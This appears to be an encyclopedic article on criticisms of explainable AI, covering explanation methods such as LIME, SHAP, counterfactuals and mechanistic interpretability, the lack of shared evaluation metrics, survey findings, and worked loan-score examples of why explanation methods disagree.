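# Criticisms of explainable AI: different targets, no common evaluation metrics and no mechanism for intervention

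## What explainable AI produces and what its critics say is missing

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods for explaining why a machine-learning system gave an output, or how the system works. People need these methods because nobody writes down the rules a machine-learning model follows. In older rule-based software, a programmer wrote the rules, and a program such as MYCIN, a 1970s research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from a training procedure that adjusts numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, until the model's outputs fit the examples in the data. A person who reads those parameters one by one learns little about how the model works.

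Critics of explainable AI make three linked complaints. The methods describe different things, so nobody can compare their results directly. Researchers have no agreed way to score an explanation. People who receive an explanation often cannot use it to change the system or its decision.

### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a symptom, a word or a pixel, a score for its contribution to an output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method of this kind. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In one example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME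 lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and the prediction being explained among the features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 30% chance of default on average and 45% for one applicant. SHAP might explain the 15-point difference by adding 12 points for her debt and 6 for her late payments, and subtracting 3 for her income. For images, researchers often use gradients, which measure how much the output would shift under a tiny change to each pixel. The result is a saliency map, a picture in which the most influential pixels are bright. A map for the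 label "dog" might highlight the ears and muzzle.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For the same loan applicant, it might be that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $4,000 less.

Data attribution identifies the training examples that most influenced a model's output. For a scan that a model labels as cancer, the method might return five training scans without which the model would have been less confident. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a simpler, related method called explanation by example, which reports the past cases most similar to the new one according to the model's internal representation. A doctor would learn that a tumour resembles certain malignant tumours, but not whether those tumours influenced the model's behaviour.

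Concept-based methods describe a model's internal state using ideas that people can name. A neural network turns an input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single number seldom corresponds to a single idea. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to represent those activations using only a few active features at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. For one sentence, the output might be the labels "legal contract" and "French".

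In the analysis of internal computation, also called mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find which parts of a network carry out a task and how they work together. In one technique, causal tracing, they add noise to the activations until the model can no longer answer a factual question. They then restore the clean values in one part of the network at a time and note where the right answer returns. An explanation of this type might be that one layer carries "Japan", another carries "capital city", and the combination leads to "Tokyo".

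Large language models can also write their own explanations. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model generates intermediate steps before its answer, such as "three boxes of 12 make 36 pencils, and 36 minus 5 is 31". Those steps may or may not have helped produce the answer. Lipton raised this problem in 2016 about an earlier system, in which researchers trained one model to play a game and another to describe its strategy in words, using explanations collected from human players. He noted that the second model's descriptions could be plausible and still fail to reflect how the first model made its decisions.

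### Post-hoc explanations and interpretable models

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) class all of these as post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after training. The label fits a language model's written reasoning only loosely, since the same model generates both the reasoning and the answer. The alternative to post-hoc explanation is an interpretable model, one simple enough by design for a person to follow its decision rule directly, such as a short decision tree or a scoring sheet on which a doctor adds up points for age and blood pressure. Such a model needs no second procedure to explain it, so the explanation cannot differ from how the model decides.

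Whether a model is simple depends on its size as well as its type. Under Lipton's strictest test, a person must be able to work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of features fails that test, as does a very deep decision tree, while a compact neural network may come closer to passing. Simple models are not always less accurate. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as readable as a clinical scoring sheet. Moshkovitz and colleagues also prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

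Much of the literature confuses explaining a black box with designing an interpretable model. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says that review papers have "universally failed" to separate the two, and that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa.

### Ten years of the same complaints

The early case for XAI rested on examples in which an explanation exposed a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation suggested a remedy, removing the message headers, but this was not enough because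 the classifier then relied on the names of prolific posters.

Lipton's critique, published the same year, already contains all three complaints. He found that researchers wanted interpretability for different and sometimes non-overlapping reasons, and used the word for different properties of a model. He read new European Union rules, due to take effect in 2018, as giving people affected by algorithmic decisions a right to explanation. He considered it an open question how anyone could prove an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". The same rules suggested that people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions. To help them do that, an explanation would have to contain claims that could turn out false, and give the person some way to get the decision changed if they did. Lipton found little published work on this.

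Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, developed the complaint about evaluation. Researchers at the time either showed that a system was useful in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable and looked for the best model in that class. They argued that both approaches relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". That sense is not enough to compare methods that differ in kind. For example, a model that uses few features and a model that compares each case with a few stored prototypes are both sparse, but there is no common unit for measuring which is sparser. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, but admitted that each cell would require an expensive study in a real application.

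Both papers also give a reason to expect that a universal score will be hard to define. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to goals that people care about but cannot express as a formula, such as ethics in hiring. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace it to an "incompleteness" in how people have formalised the problem. If people ask for explanations mainly when they cannot write down what they want, they will also struggle to write a single formula for the quality of an explanation.

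Later critics made the same criticism. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) presents Lipton's paper and that of Doshi-Velez and Kim as responses to a lack of consensus and rigour, and turns from definitions to research practice. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) traces serious flaws in XAI research to a "chaos of explanation metrics". In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022), Gilpin, Paley and colleagues found little agreement on what counts as an explanation and warned that XAI could lead people to trust systems that nobody had shown to be trustworthy. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, reports that many research teams still used evaluation methods they had designed themselves. The survey attributes this to the youth of the field, though that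 explanation had become less convincing eight years after Lipton's paper.

Defenders of XAI accept much of this criticism. Cinà and colleagues, who discuss seven criticisms of XAI in medicine, agree that explanations have no obvious ground truth, meaning a known correct answer to check them against, but they see this as a reason to run more experiments with users. They reply to the objection that people misread explanations by saying that researchers misread p-values too, and nobody proposes to give up significance testing because of it.

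Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that results in explainable AI do not accumulate because researchers built methods before settling what the methods were for or how to tell whether they succeeded. Their criticism covers methods that claim to be useful to somebody, but not research on model internals whose main aim is scientific understanding. They gathered evidence from a survey of papers and a survey of people.

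### What researchers publish and what practitioners report

For their survey of papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues searched abstracts from three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) for "explainable", "interpretable" and the matching nouns. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to screen out papers on other subjects and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the remaining 617. The questions covered what each paper claimed to do, not its scientific merit.

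The model labelled 77% of the papers as proposing a new method, 11% as formally defining interpretability or explainability, and 11% as including a study with human users. It labelled 56% as testing faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the behaviour of the model being explained.

The reliability of these figures depends on the labelling, and the researchers checked little of it. They answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand, out of more than 12,000, and agreed with the language model on 22 (88%). With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The finding that most papers propose methods would hold despite errors of that size. The two figures of 11% are about as large as the observed error rate, so they support little more than the description "uncommon".

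The sample also includes many papers on methods other than those being criticised. The language model classed about half the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues date the papers to 2023 and 2024, although their results include a column for ICLR 2025. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In a smaller check on two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language processing, the share with user studies was nearer 20%. Another result seems to conflict with the complaint about action, since 76% of the papers claimed to show a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model or finding a spurious correlation. But an experiment in a paper can show such a benefit without anyone outside the research team using the explanation.

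In the survey of people, 43 researchers and practitioners described a recent project. Moshkovitz and colleagues excluded nine who had used only interpretable models and reported on the other 34, of whom 70.6% worked in academia. Respondents could give more than one answer to a question.

| Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
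| Chose a method because rigorous research backed it | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |
| Had trouble fitting the method into existing workflows | 38.2% |
| Found the method moderately or significantly helpful | 76.5% |

The 24 people who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques, which suggests they had little guidance in choosing one. The last row of the table shows that 26 of the 34 people found their method helpful, but 15 did not know how to check an explanation, so at least seven said both. Their explanations may still have helped them, but they had no way to tell whether an explanation was correct or only persuasive.

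The 34 respondents were mostly academics and cannot represent everyone who uses XAI, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond. All nine excluded respondents found their interpretable models helpful, but three did not know how to check the quality of an explanation and three had trouble with workflows, so interpretable models apparently do not eliminate either problem.

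### How the complaints depend on one another

An explanation is hard to test when it is unclear what it is meant to describe. The 12 points that SHAP assigned to the loan applicant's debt might describe how the lender's model calculates her score, how debt and default go together in the population, or what would happen to her score if she paid the debt off. Each reading needs a different test, and the number could pass one and fail another. Similarly, Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that researchers have devised several tests of faithfulness for saliency maps, which capture different requirements and sometimes give conflicting results for the same method.

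Acting on an explanation depends on both its definition and its test. A developer who removes a feature because of its high score assumes that the score describes the model and that somebody has verified this. Knowing what someone intends to do with an explanation also helps to define its target. A developer hunting for leaked data needs to know what the model relies on, while the applicant needs to know which changes she could make to alter the decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore say that researchers may start from a definition, a test or an application, provided that the three end up consistent.

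Engineers made deep learning work long before anyone could explain why it worked, and XAI could progress the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in rising predictive accuracy on shared benchmarks, and that XAI has no counterpart. This is a good reply for the field as a whole, but a weaker one for single cases. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, found the obvious fault in the newsgroup classifier without an agreed theory of explanation.

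An explanation with a clear target may still not be useful. A counterfactual explanation, for example, has a precise meaning, and anyone with access to the model can test it by running the model on the altered input. But if the alteration makes the loan applicant ten years younger, she can't act on the explanation even though it is correct.

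## What a given explanation is about

How useful an explanation is depends on what its reader wants to do. A counterfactual explanation might tell a loan applicant that she would have been approved if she were ten years younger. She cannot act on that, but if she suspects age discrimination, it may be the evidence she needs to contest the decision. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, use this example to argue against the belief that researchers will one day find a single best explanation technique. An explanation's correctness, by contrast, depends on what it claims to describe.

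The explanation target is the process or relation that an explanation is meant to describe. Philosophers of science separate the thing to be explained, the statement that explains it, and the link between the two. A line such as "savings: −2" supplies only the explaining statement. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that many properties that limit how people should read an explanation are not visible in the explanation itself. For example, two bar charts can look alike but describe different things.

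### Five possible targets

Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans to score new applicants from their income, savings and missed payments. An explanation of a rejection could describe any of five things.

A model's input-output function maps every possible set of feature values to a score, regardless of how the model computes it. Gradients, LIME, counterfactuals and the most common form of SHAP describe how the score in this function depends on the features. Anyone who can run the model can catch an error in such an explanation. If the explanation implies that an extra $1,000 of income adds half a point to the score and the model adds two, the explanation is wrong. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares these methods to the mean or the median. A gradient or a set of Shapley values reduces a complicated function to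 a short list of numbers, much as a mean reduces a large dataset to one number.

Some of these methods ignore how the model does its calculation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of feature attribution, lists a property called implementation invariance, which requires a method to give identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. A method with this property cannot reveal a network's inner workings, because it returns the same result for networks that compute the same function in different ways.

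A second possible target is the relation in the data, meaning how features and outcomes go together in the population. One version of SHAP is closer to this target because, when it treats a feature as unknown, it fills in values that usually accompany the known ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, but this version of SHAP still gave it credit because it correlates with features the model does use. That credit is false as a statement about the model's formula but reasonable as one about the population, since knowing someone's body mass index helps to guess the model's prediction. An explanation of this kind is wrong if the relation is absent from the population, and checking that requires data as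 well as the model. The two targets differ most for suppressor variables, which improve a prediction while being unrelated to the outcome.

Critics can easily swap one target for another without noticing. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, defines a faithful explanation as one that matches the true relations between features and outcomes, whereas the usual definition is that it matches the model. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula, trained several kinds of model on them, all with low error, and compared their Shapley values. The formula gives 25 points to credit utilisation and 24 to past delinquencies. A random forest's Shapley values kept that order, at 24 and 22.4, while a convolutional network's reversed it, at 22.6 and 25.4. Li takes these differences as a sign that no single explanation is valid. That follows only if the explanations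 were meant to describe the formula. Because the models differ, each set of values could correctly describe its own model.

Causal tracing, sparse autoencoders and the other mechanistic methods address the internal computation, which is the series of steps by which a network gets from input to output. Researchers use them to find out which parts of the network carry which information and what effect those parts have. They test a claim about a part by changing that part and checking whether the output changes as claimed. Freiesleben and König describe claims that fail this test. For example, some units in an image classifier become active when a bird's wings are in view, but removing a unit that supposedly represents wings makes little or no difference to the predictions.

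Researchers disagree about whether probing is a behavioural or a mechanistic method. In probing, they train a small classifier to read some property from a network's activations. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, class it as behavioural, together with LIME and SHAP, while Bordt and colleagues list it among the mechanistic methods. Both choices are defensible. A probe works on internal activations, but its success shows only that the information is present. As the wing example shows, a network may carry information without relying on it.

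The training history consists of the examples a model learned from and the procedure that fitted the model to them. Data attribution addresses this target, and the direct way to test it is to retrain the model without the examples it identifies. The lender's model, for example, might penalize missed payments heavily because of a few hundred loans from a recession. Nobody could work that out from the finished function, since different loan records could have produced the same weights. Only 2% of the conference papers surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues were about data attribution.

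A language model's own verbal account is the explanation it writes when someone asks for the reasons behind its decision. Like SHAP's points for debt, a sentence such as "her income was too low" could be about the function, the population or the network's computation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes naming the target the first requirement for any such account. It lists six possible targets, including the rule applied, the information used and the order of search, and notes that each needs its own kind of evidence. The claim that income made the difference, for example, is wrong if changing the income doesn't change the answer.

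*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, and that asking for an explanation may influence the decision itself. If it does, the explanation may describe a decision that the model would not have made without the request.

### Training a model to describe its own computations

One response is to train language models on explanations with a definite target. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to collect correct answers to three kinds of question about a model, then trained "explainer" models to give those answers in words. The first kind was about what sort of input activates an internal feature. The second was about what happens to the output when activations from one sentence, such as "Rome is the capital of",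 replace those from another, such as "Paris is the capital of". The third was about whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if an attached hint, such as "Hint: B", were removed.

Training made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers about Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba. An answer was exactly correct only if the explainer predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be.

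| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |

The researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint mattered in about half of cases, but the untrained model predicted that it mattered in only 8.6%. Its account was therefore wrong about the input-output function, the easiest of the five targets to check.

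Li and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to their own workings, since a trained copy of Qwen described Qwen better than a trained copy of Llama did. But when a copy of Llama-3.1-8B described that model's internal features, it scored 76.2 out of 100, and its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, a negligible difference. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first aligned its activations with those of the target. Li and colleagues suggest that a model does better the more its activations resemble the target's, so a closely related model may do as well as the target itself.

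The training data gave these explainers clear targets. Answers about hints concern the input-output function, and answers about features and activations concern the internal computation. The explanations are only as reliable as the methods that produced the training answers. On an automatic test of how well a description predicts a feature's activity, the explainer scored 45.1 and the reference labels scored 43.3. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in the labels.

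The model being explained can also change during training. Li and colleagues kept that model fixed and trained a copy to explain it, so the copy learned to describe the model as it was before training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that researchers cannot compute the correct answers once and reuse them, because the answers depend on a specific model's decisions, which training changes. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports, however, that a model's descriptions can match its changed behaviour more closely than they match the fixed answers used in training. Even so, Li and colleagues advise checking such descriptions against direct experiments wherever the stakes are high.

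### One applicant, three correct answers

Naming the target does not settle everything, because there are many questions to ask about a single function. A simple loan score shows this:

score = 0.5 × income + 2 × savings − 4 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of dollars and savings are in tens of thousands. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 20. One applicant earns $30,000, has $10,000 in savings and has missed one payment, so she scores 15 + 2 − 4 = 13 and the lender turns her down. Applicants on average earn $50,000, have $20,000 in savings and have missed 0.5 payments, for a score of 27. Which feature mattered most to her rejection?

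Let wᵢ be the weight on feature i, xᵢ the applicant's value, μᵢ the average value and σᵢ the standard deviation, which measures how much the feature varies between applicants. It is 10 for income and 3 for savings. For a linear score f, three common methods reduce to these formulas:

gradient: ∂f/∂xᵢ = wᵢ

Shapley value: φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

counterfactual distance, changing one feature only: dᵢ = (20 − f(x)) / (|wᵢ| × σᵢ)

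| | Income | Savings | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, in points per unit | 0.5 | 2 | −4 |
| Shapley value, in points | −10 | −2 | −2 |
| Change needed for approval | +$14,000 | +$35,000 | impossible |
| The same change in standard deviations | 1.4 | 1.17 | impossible |

Ranking by gradient puts missed payments first, because one more would lower the applicant's score by four points, while another $1,000 of income would raise it by half a point.

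The Shapley value divides up the 14 points between her score and the average. The method starts with the average applicant, replaces the average values with hers one at a time, and measures how far the score moves. Changing income from 50 to 30 lowers the score from 27 to 17, by far the largest step. Changing savings lowers it to 15, and changing missed payments lowers it to 13. The size of each step usually depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. In a linear score the order makes no difference, and the formula above, which Chen and colleagues give for the version of SHAP that describes the model, is exact.

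A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would give the applicant the seven more points she needs for approval. An extra $14,000 of income (1.4 standard deviations) or $35,000 of savings (1.17 standard deviations) would be enough, so savings need the smaller change in standard deviations. Missed payments have the largest gradient, but reducing them to zero would bring her score only to 17, so that change alone would not get her approved.

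All three answers are correct, and anyone can check them by putting numbers into the formula. They differ because one concerns a small change in one feature, another a comparison with the average applicant, and the third the distance to approval.

The rankings also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model. If income is measured in tens of thousands of dollars, as savings already are, its weight becomes 5 and it ranks first by gradient. The Shapley values stay the same, because the weight and the gap between applicant and average change in opposite proportions. The counterfactual ranks income first if distance is measured in dollars, because $14,000 of income is less than $35,000 of savings, but it ranks savings first if distance is measured in standard deviations.

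The counterfactual and the gradient seemed to conflict partly because they used different units. When both use standard deviations, they agree on income and savings. One standard deviation of income adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and one of savings adds 2 × 3 = 6, so both methods rank savings above income.

Shapley values depend heavily on the baseline, the case the method compares the applicant with. The average applicant could be replaced with a successful one who earns $32,000, has $40,000 in savings, has never missed a payment and scores 24. The Shapley values would then be −1 for income, −6 for savings and −4 for missed payments, so income would go from the largest contribution to the smallest. Changing the baseline does not affect the gradient or the counterfactual.

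Sarpong and Commey show the same effect in a function where the features interact. For f = x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1), starting from a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises to 1 only when both features change. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, therefore gives each feature ½. From a baseline of (1, 0), only the second feature has to change, so it gets all the credit, for an attribution of (0, 1). Sarpong and Commey consider each result valid relative to its own baseline. They want researchers to report choices such as the comparison case, what it means for a feature to be absent, and which nearby inputs count as local.

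The counterfactual also involves a choice, because any mixture of extra income and savings that adds seven points would get the applicant approved. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) describes AI explanations in general as almost never unique. Bordt and colleagues use a formula in which the distance is the sum of the changes to each feature. If those changes are measured in standard deviations and missed payments are held fixed, the shortest route to approval is a change to savings alone. With straight-line distance, the shortest route is a mixture of about $5,700 more income and $20,700 more savings.

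### Why different targets have no common scale

Some of the disagreement researchers measure between methods on real models may be as harmless as this. It also supports a four-premise argument against ranking all explanation methods on one scale of correctness.

1. An explanation is correct when it gives the right answer to its own question. The gradient is not a failed attempt to find the applicant's shortest route to approval.
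2. Questions about different targets can have different right answers for the same model and the same person. The loan score shows that this can happen even with questions about one function.
3. A scale of correctness needs a reference answer, so that a score can measure how far each explanation departs from it.
4. Where the right answers differ, a reference that suits one question will count correct answers to the others as errors.

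A method's position on such a scale therefore depends on which question was used to set the reference. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of SHAP, one that describes the model and one that spreads credit among correlated features, and each did better on a different test. In a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced the features with their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the version that describes the model. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the version that spreads credit recovered more of the 40. The loan result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the Shapley value from the version that describes the model is exactly the effect of replacing a feature with its average, which is what the test measured.

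Bordt and colleagues make a similar point with the mean and the median. Statisticians know what each is good for, and it would be absurd to run a benchmark on representative distributions to find out which interprets them better. The comparison is fair, but statisticians do rank the two for a stated task, such as estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution from a small sample.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because a critic could measure each method's error against its own reference answer and compare the sizes of the errors. Methods for approximating the same Shapley values can be compared this way, which is consistent with the argument. But the comparison gives little guidance when methods have different targets. All three answers about the loan applicant have an error of zero, so comparing errors doesn't help someone choose between them. When the errors are above zero,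 someone still has to decide how many points of Shapley value are as bad as a tenth of a standard deviation of distance, and that depends on what the explanation is for.

People can draw false conclusions from a correctly calculated explanation. Freiesleben and König call it a misconception that XAI methods can be wrong, because each describes whatever aspect of the model it formally describes. Their argument covers only the number a method returns. One mistake that Bordt and colleagues list is assuming that a feature with zero attribution is irrelevant to the prediction. In the product example, the first feature gets zero attribution with the baseline (1, 0), yet setting that feature to zero would make the output zero.

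### The objection that there is only one model

One might object that all these explanations are of the same model, so that each method gives a partial view of it and a better method would show more.

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang (2025) gives the objection some support by arguing that methods for attributing a model's behavior to input features, training data and internal components differ mainly in perspective. They share techniques such as perturbation, in which researchers remove an input feature, a past loan in the training data or a unit in the network and see what changes. Because of this overlap, an improvement in one area may carry over to another. But methods that share a technique can still explain different things, just as mercury thermometers and barometers measure different things. When they do, their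 results can't be ranked against each other.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) goes further in treating post-hoc methods as simple approximations of one function near one input. It proves that approximation errors are unavoidable for complicated functions. If a simple explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood of the input, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of that type could achieve over all inputs. But approximation error cannot be why the three methods give different rankings for the loan score, because a linear explanation of that score is exact everywhere and the theorem does not imply any error.

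The loan score also shows that saying an explanation is about "the model" leaves much unspecified. The entire model is three weights and a threshold of 20. These are enough to calculate the gradient, but the Shapley values also need the average applicant and the counterfactual ranking needs the standard deviations, both of which come from the population. The weights and threshold reveal even less about other targets, such as the internal computation and training history. A second lender could first combine income and savings into a measure of resources and then subtract the penalty for missed payments. Its scores would match the first lender's exactly, but its internal computation would be different, and perhaps its training history too. *GFGE* (2026), which attempts to unify explanation methods, starts by distinguishing requests for a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible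 change and a global pattern.

The objection is partly right, because explanations of the same model have to be consistent with one another even when their targets differ. A network's internal computation determines its input-output function, though different computations can produce the same function. If a mechanistic analysis found that information about savings never reaches the output, the gradient for savings would have to be zero. A measured gradient of 2 would mean that at least one of the explanations was wrong.

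## Why explanations of the same prediction disagree

Two explanations of the same prediction can conflict because one is wrong or because they answer different questions, and readers often can't tell which. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) is the founding study of this problem, although other researchers had already found low correlations between explanation methods. Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists what they count as disagreement, measured how much of it six methods produce, and studied how people choose between conflicting explanations.

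### What data scientists count as disagreement

The study began with interviews of 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work. Of these, 22 usually ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. All but one said that the raw numbers are not comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides a prediction among the features. They instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

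Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features, ranked by size regardless of sign. Suppose two methods explain why a model rejected a loan applicant, and a plus sign means that a feature pushed towards rejection:

| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (+) | Debt (+) |
| 2 | Late payments (+) | Loan size (+) |
| 3 | Income (−) | Income (+) |
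| 4 | Savings (−) | Late payments (+) |

- Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists. Debt, late payments and income do, so it is 3/4.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position. Debt and income qualify, so it is 2/4.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign. Debt and late payments have a plus sign in both lists, while income changes sign, so it is also 2/4.
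- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. Only debt has both, so it is 1/4.

The other two measures compare how the explanations rank features chosen by the user, such as debt, late payments and income. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. It is 2/3 here because A and B differ only on whether late payments matter more than income. Rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, is 0.5 here. None of the six metrics measures correctness, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

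### How much six methods disagreed

The six methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by running the model on many combinations of features) and four that use gradients. Besides the plain gradient, these were SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value; and integrated gradients. Krishna and colleagues applied them to models trained on four datasets:

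- COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and a label of high or low risk of reoffending
- German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants
- AG News, with 127,600 sentences from news articles
- ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On the news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. For photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

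These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. The COMPAS comparison used the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. The news sentences averaged about 44 words, so random rankings would have a rank agreement of about 0.02, and a score just under 0.1 is low but better than chance. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on German Credit than on COMPAS and suggest that German Credit's larger number of features may be one reason.

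The disagreement also followed a stable pattern that random error would not produce. On COMPAS, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Krishna and colleagues had also increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and for COMPAS they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 combinations of the seven features. Sampling noise therefore explains little of the disagreement.

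### How people chose between conflicting explanations

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it and Gradient × Input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

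Choosing between explanations by intuition can defeat their purpose. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. Someone who rejected that explanation because it looked wrong would miss a warning about the model.

Fourteen participants said they encountered conflicting explanations at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to resolve the conflict, five described no way of resolving it, and two used a measure such as fidelity to the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or no method at all, which is 12 of the 14 people.

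### Different neighbourhoods around one input

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* offers a reason for the two groups of gradient methods. Its framework treats an explanation as a simple model g, usually a weighted sum, fitted to the complicated model f around an input x₀:

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random changes ξ

The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood, meaning the altered inputs on which g should match f. The loss ℓ defines what counts as a mismatch. The paper proves that eight popular methods fit this formula and differ only in these two choices. The table lists seven of them, including occlusion, which removes one feature at a time.

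| Method | How it alters the input | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Switches features on and off, with different weights on the combinations | Output |
| Occlusion | Switches single features | Output |
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | Adds noise of a chosen size | Slope |
| Integrated gradients | Scales the whole input by a factor from 0 to 1 | Slope |
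| Gradient × Input | Scales the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Slope |

The pairs of methods that agreed on COMPAS were the gradient with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with Gradient × Input. The first two differ only in how much noise they add, and the second two only in the range over which they scale the input. The pairs give different results even for a linear model, where the first pair returns each feature's weight and the second returns the weight multiplied by the feature's value. In the loan score from the previous section, the gradient ranks savings (2) above income (0.5), but Gradient × Input ranks income (15) above savings (2).

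With a nonlinear model, the explanation also depends on how large a change in the input the method considers. For example, a model might add ten points for anyone earning over $40,000 and otherwise ignore income. For an applicant earning $50,000, the gradient for income is zero, but occlusion, which replaces her income with zero, attributes ten points to it. Both values are correct, because a small raise would not change her score but losing her income would lower it by ten points.

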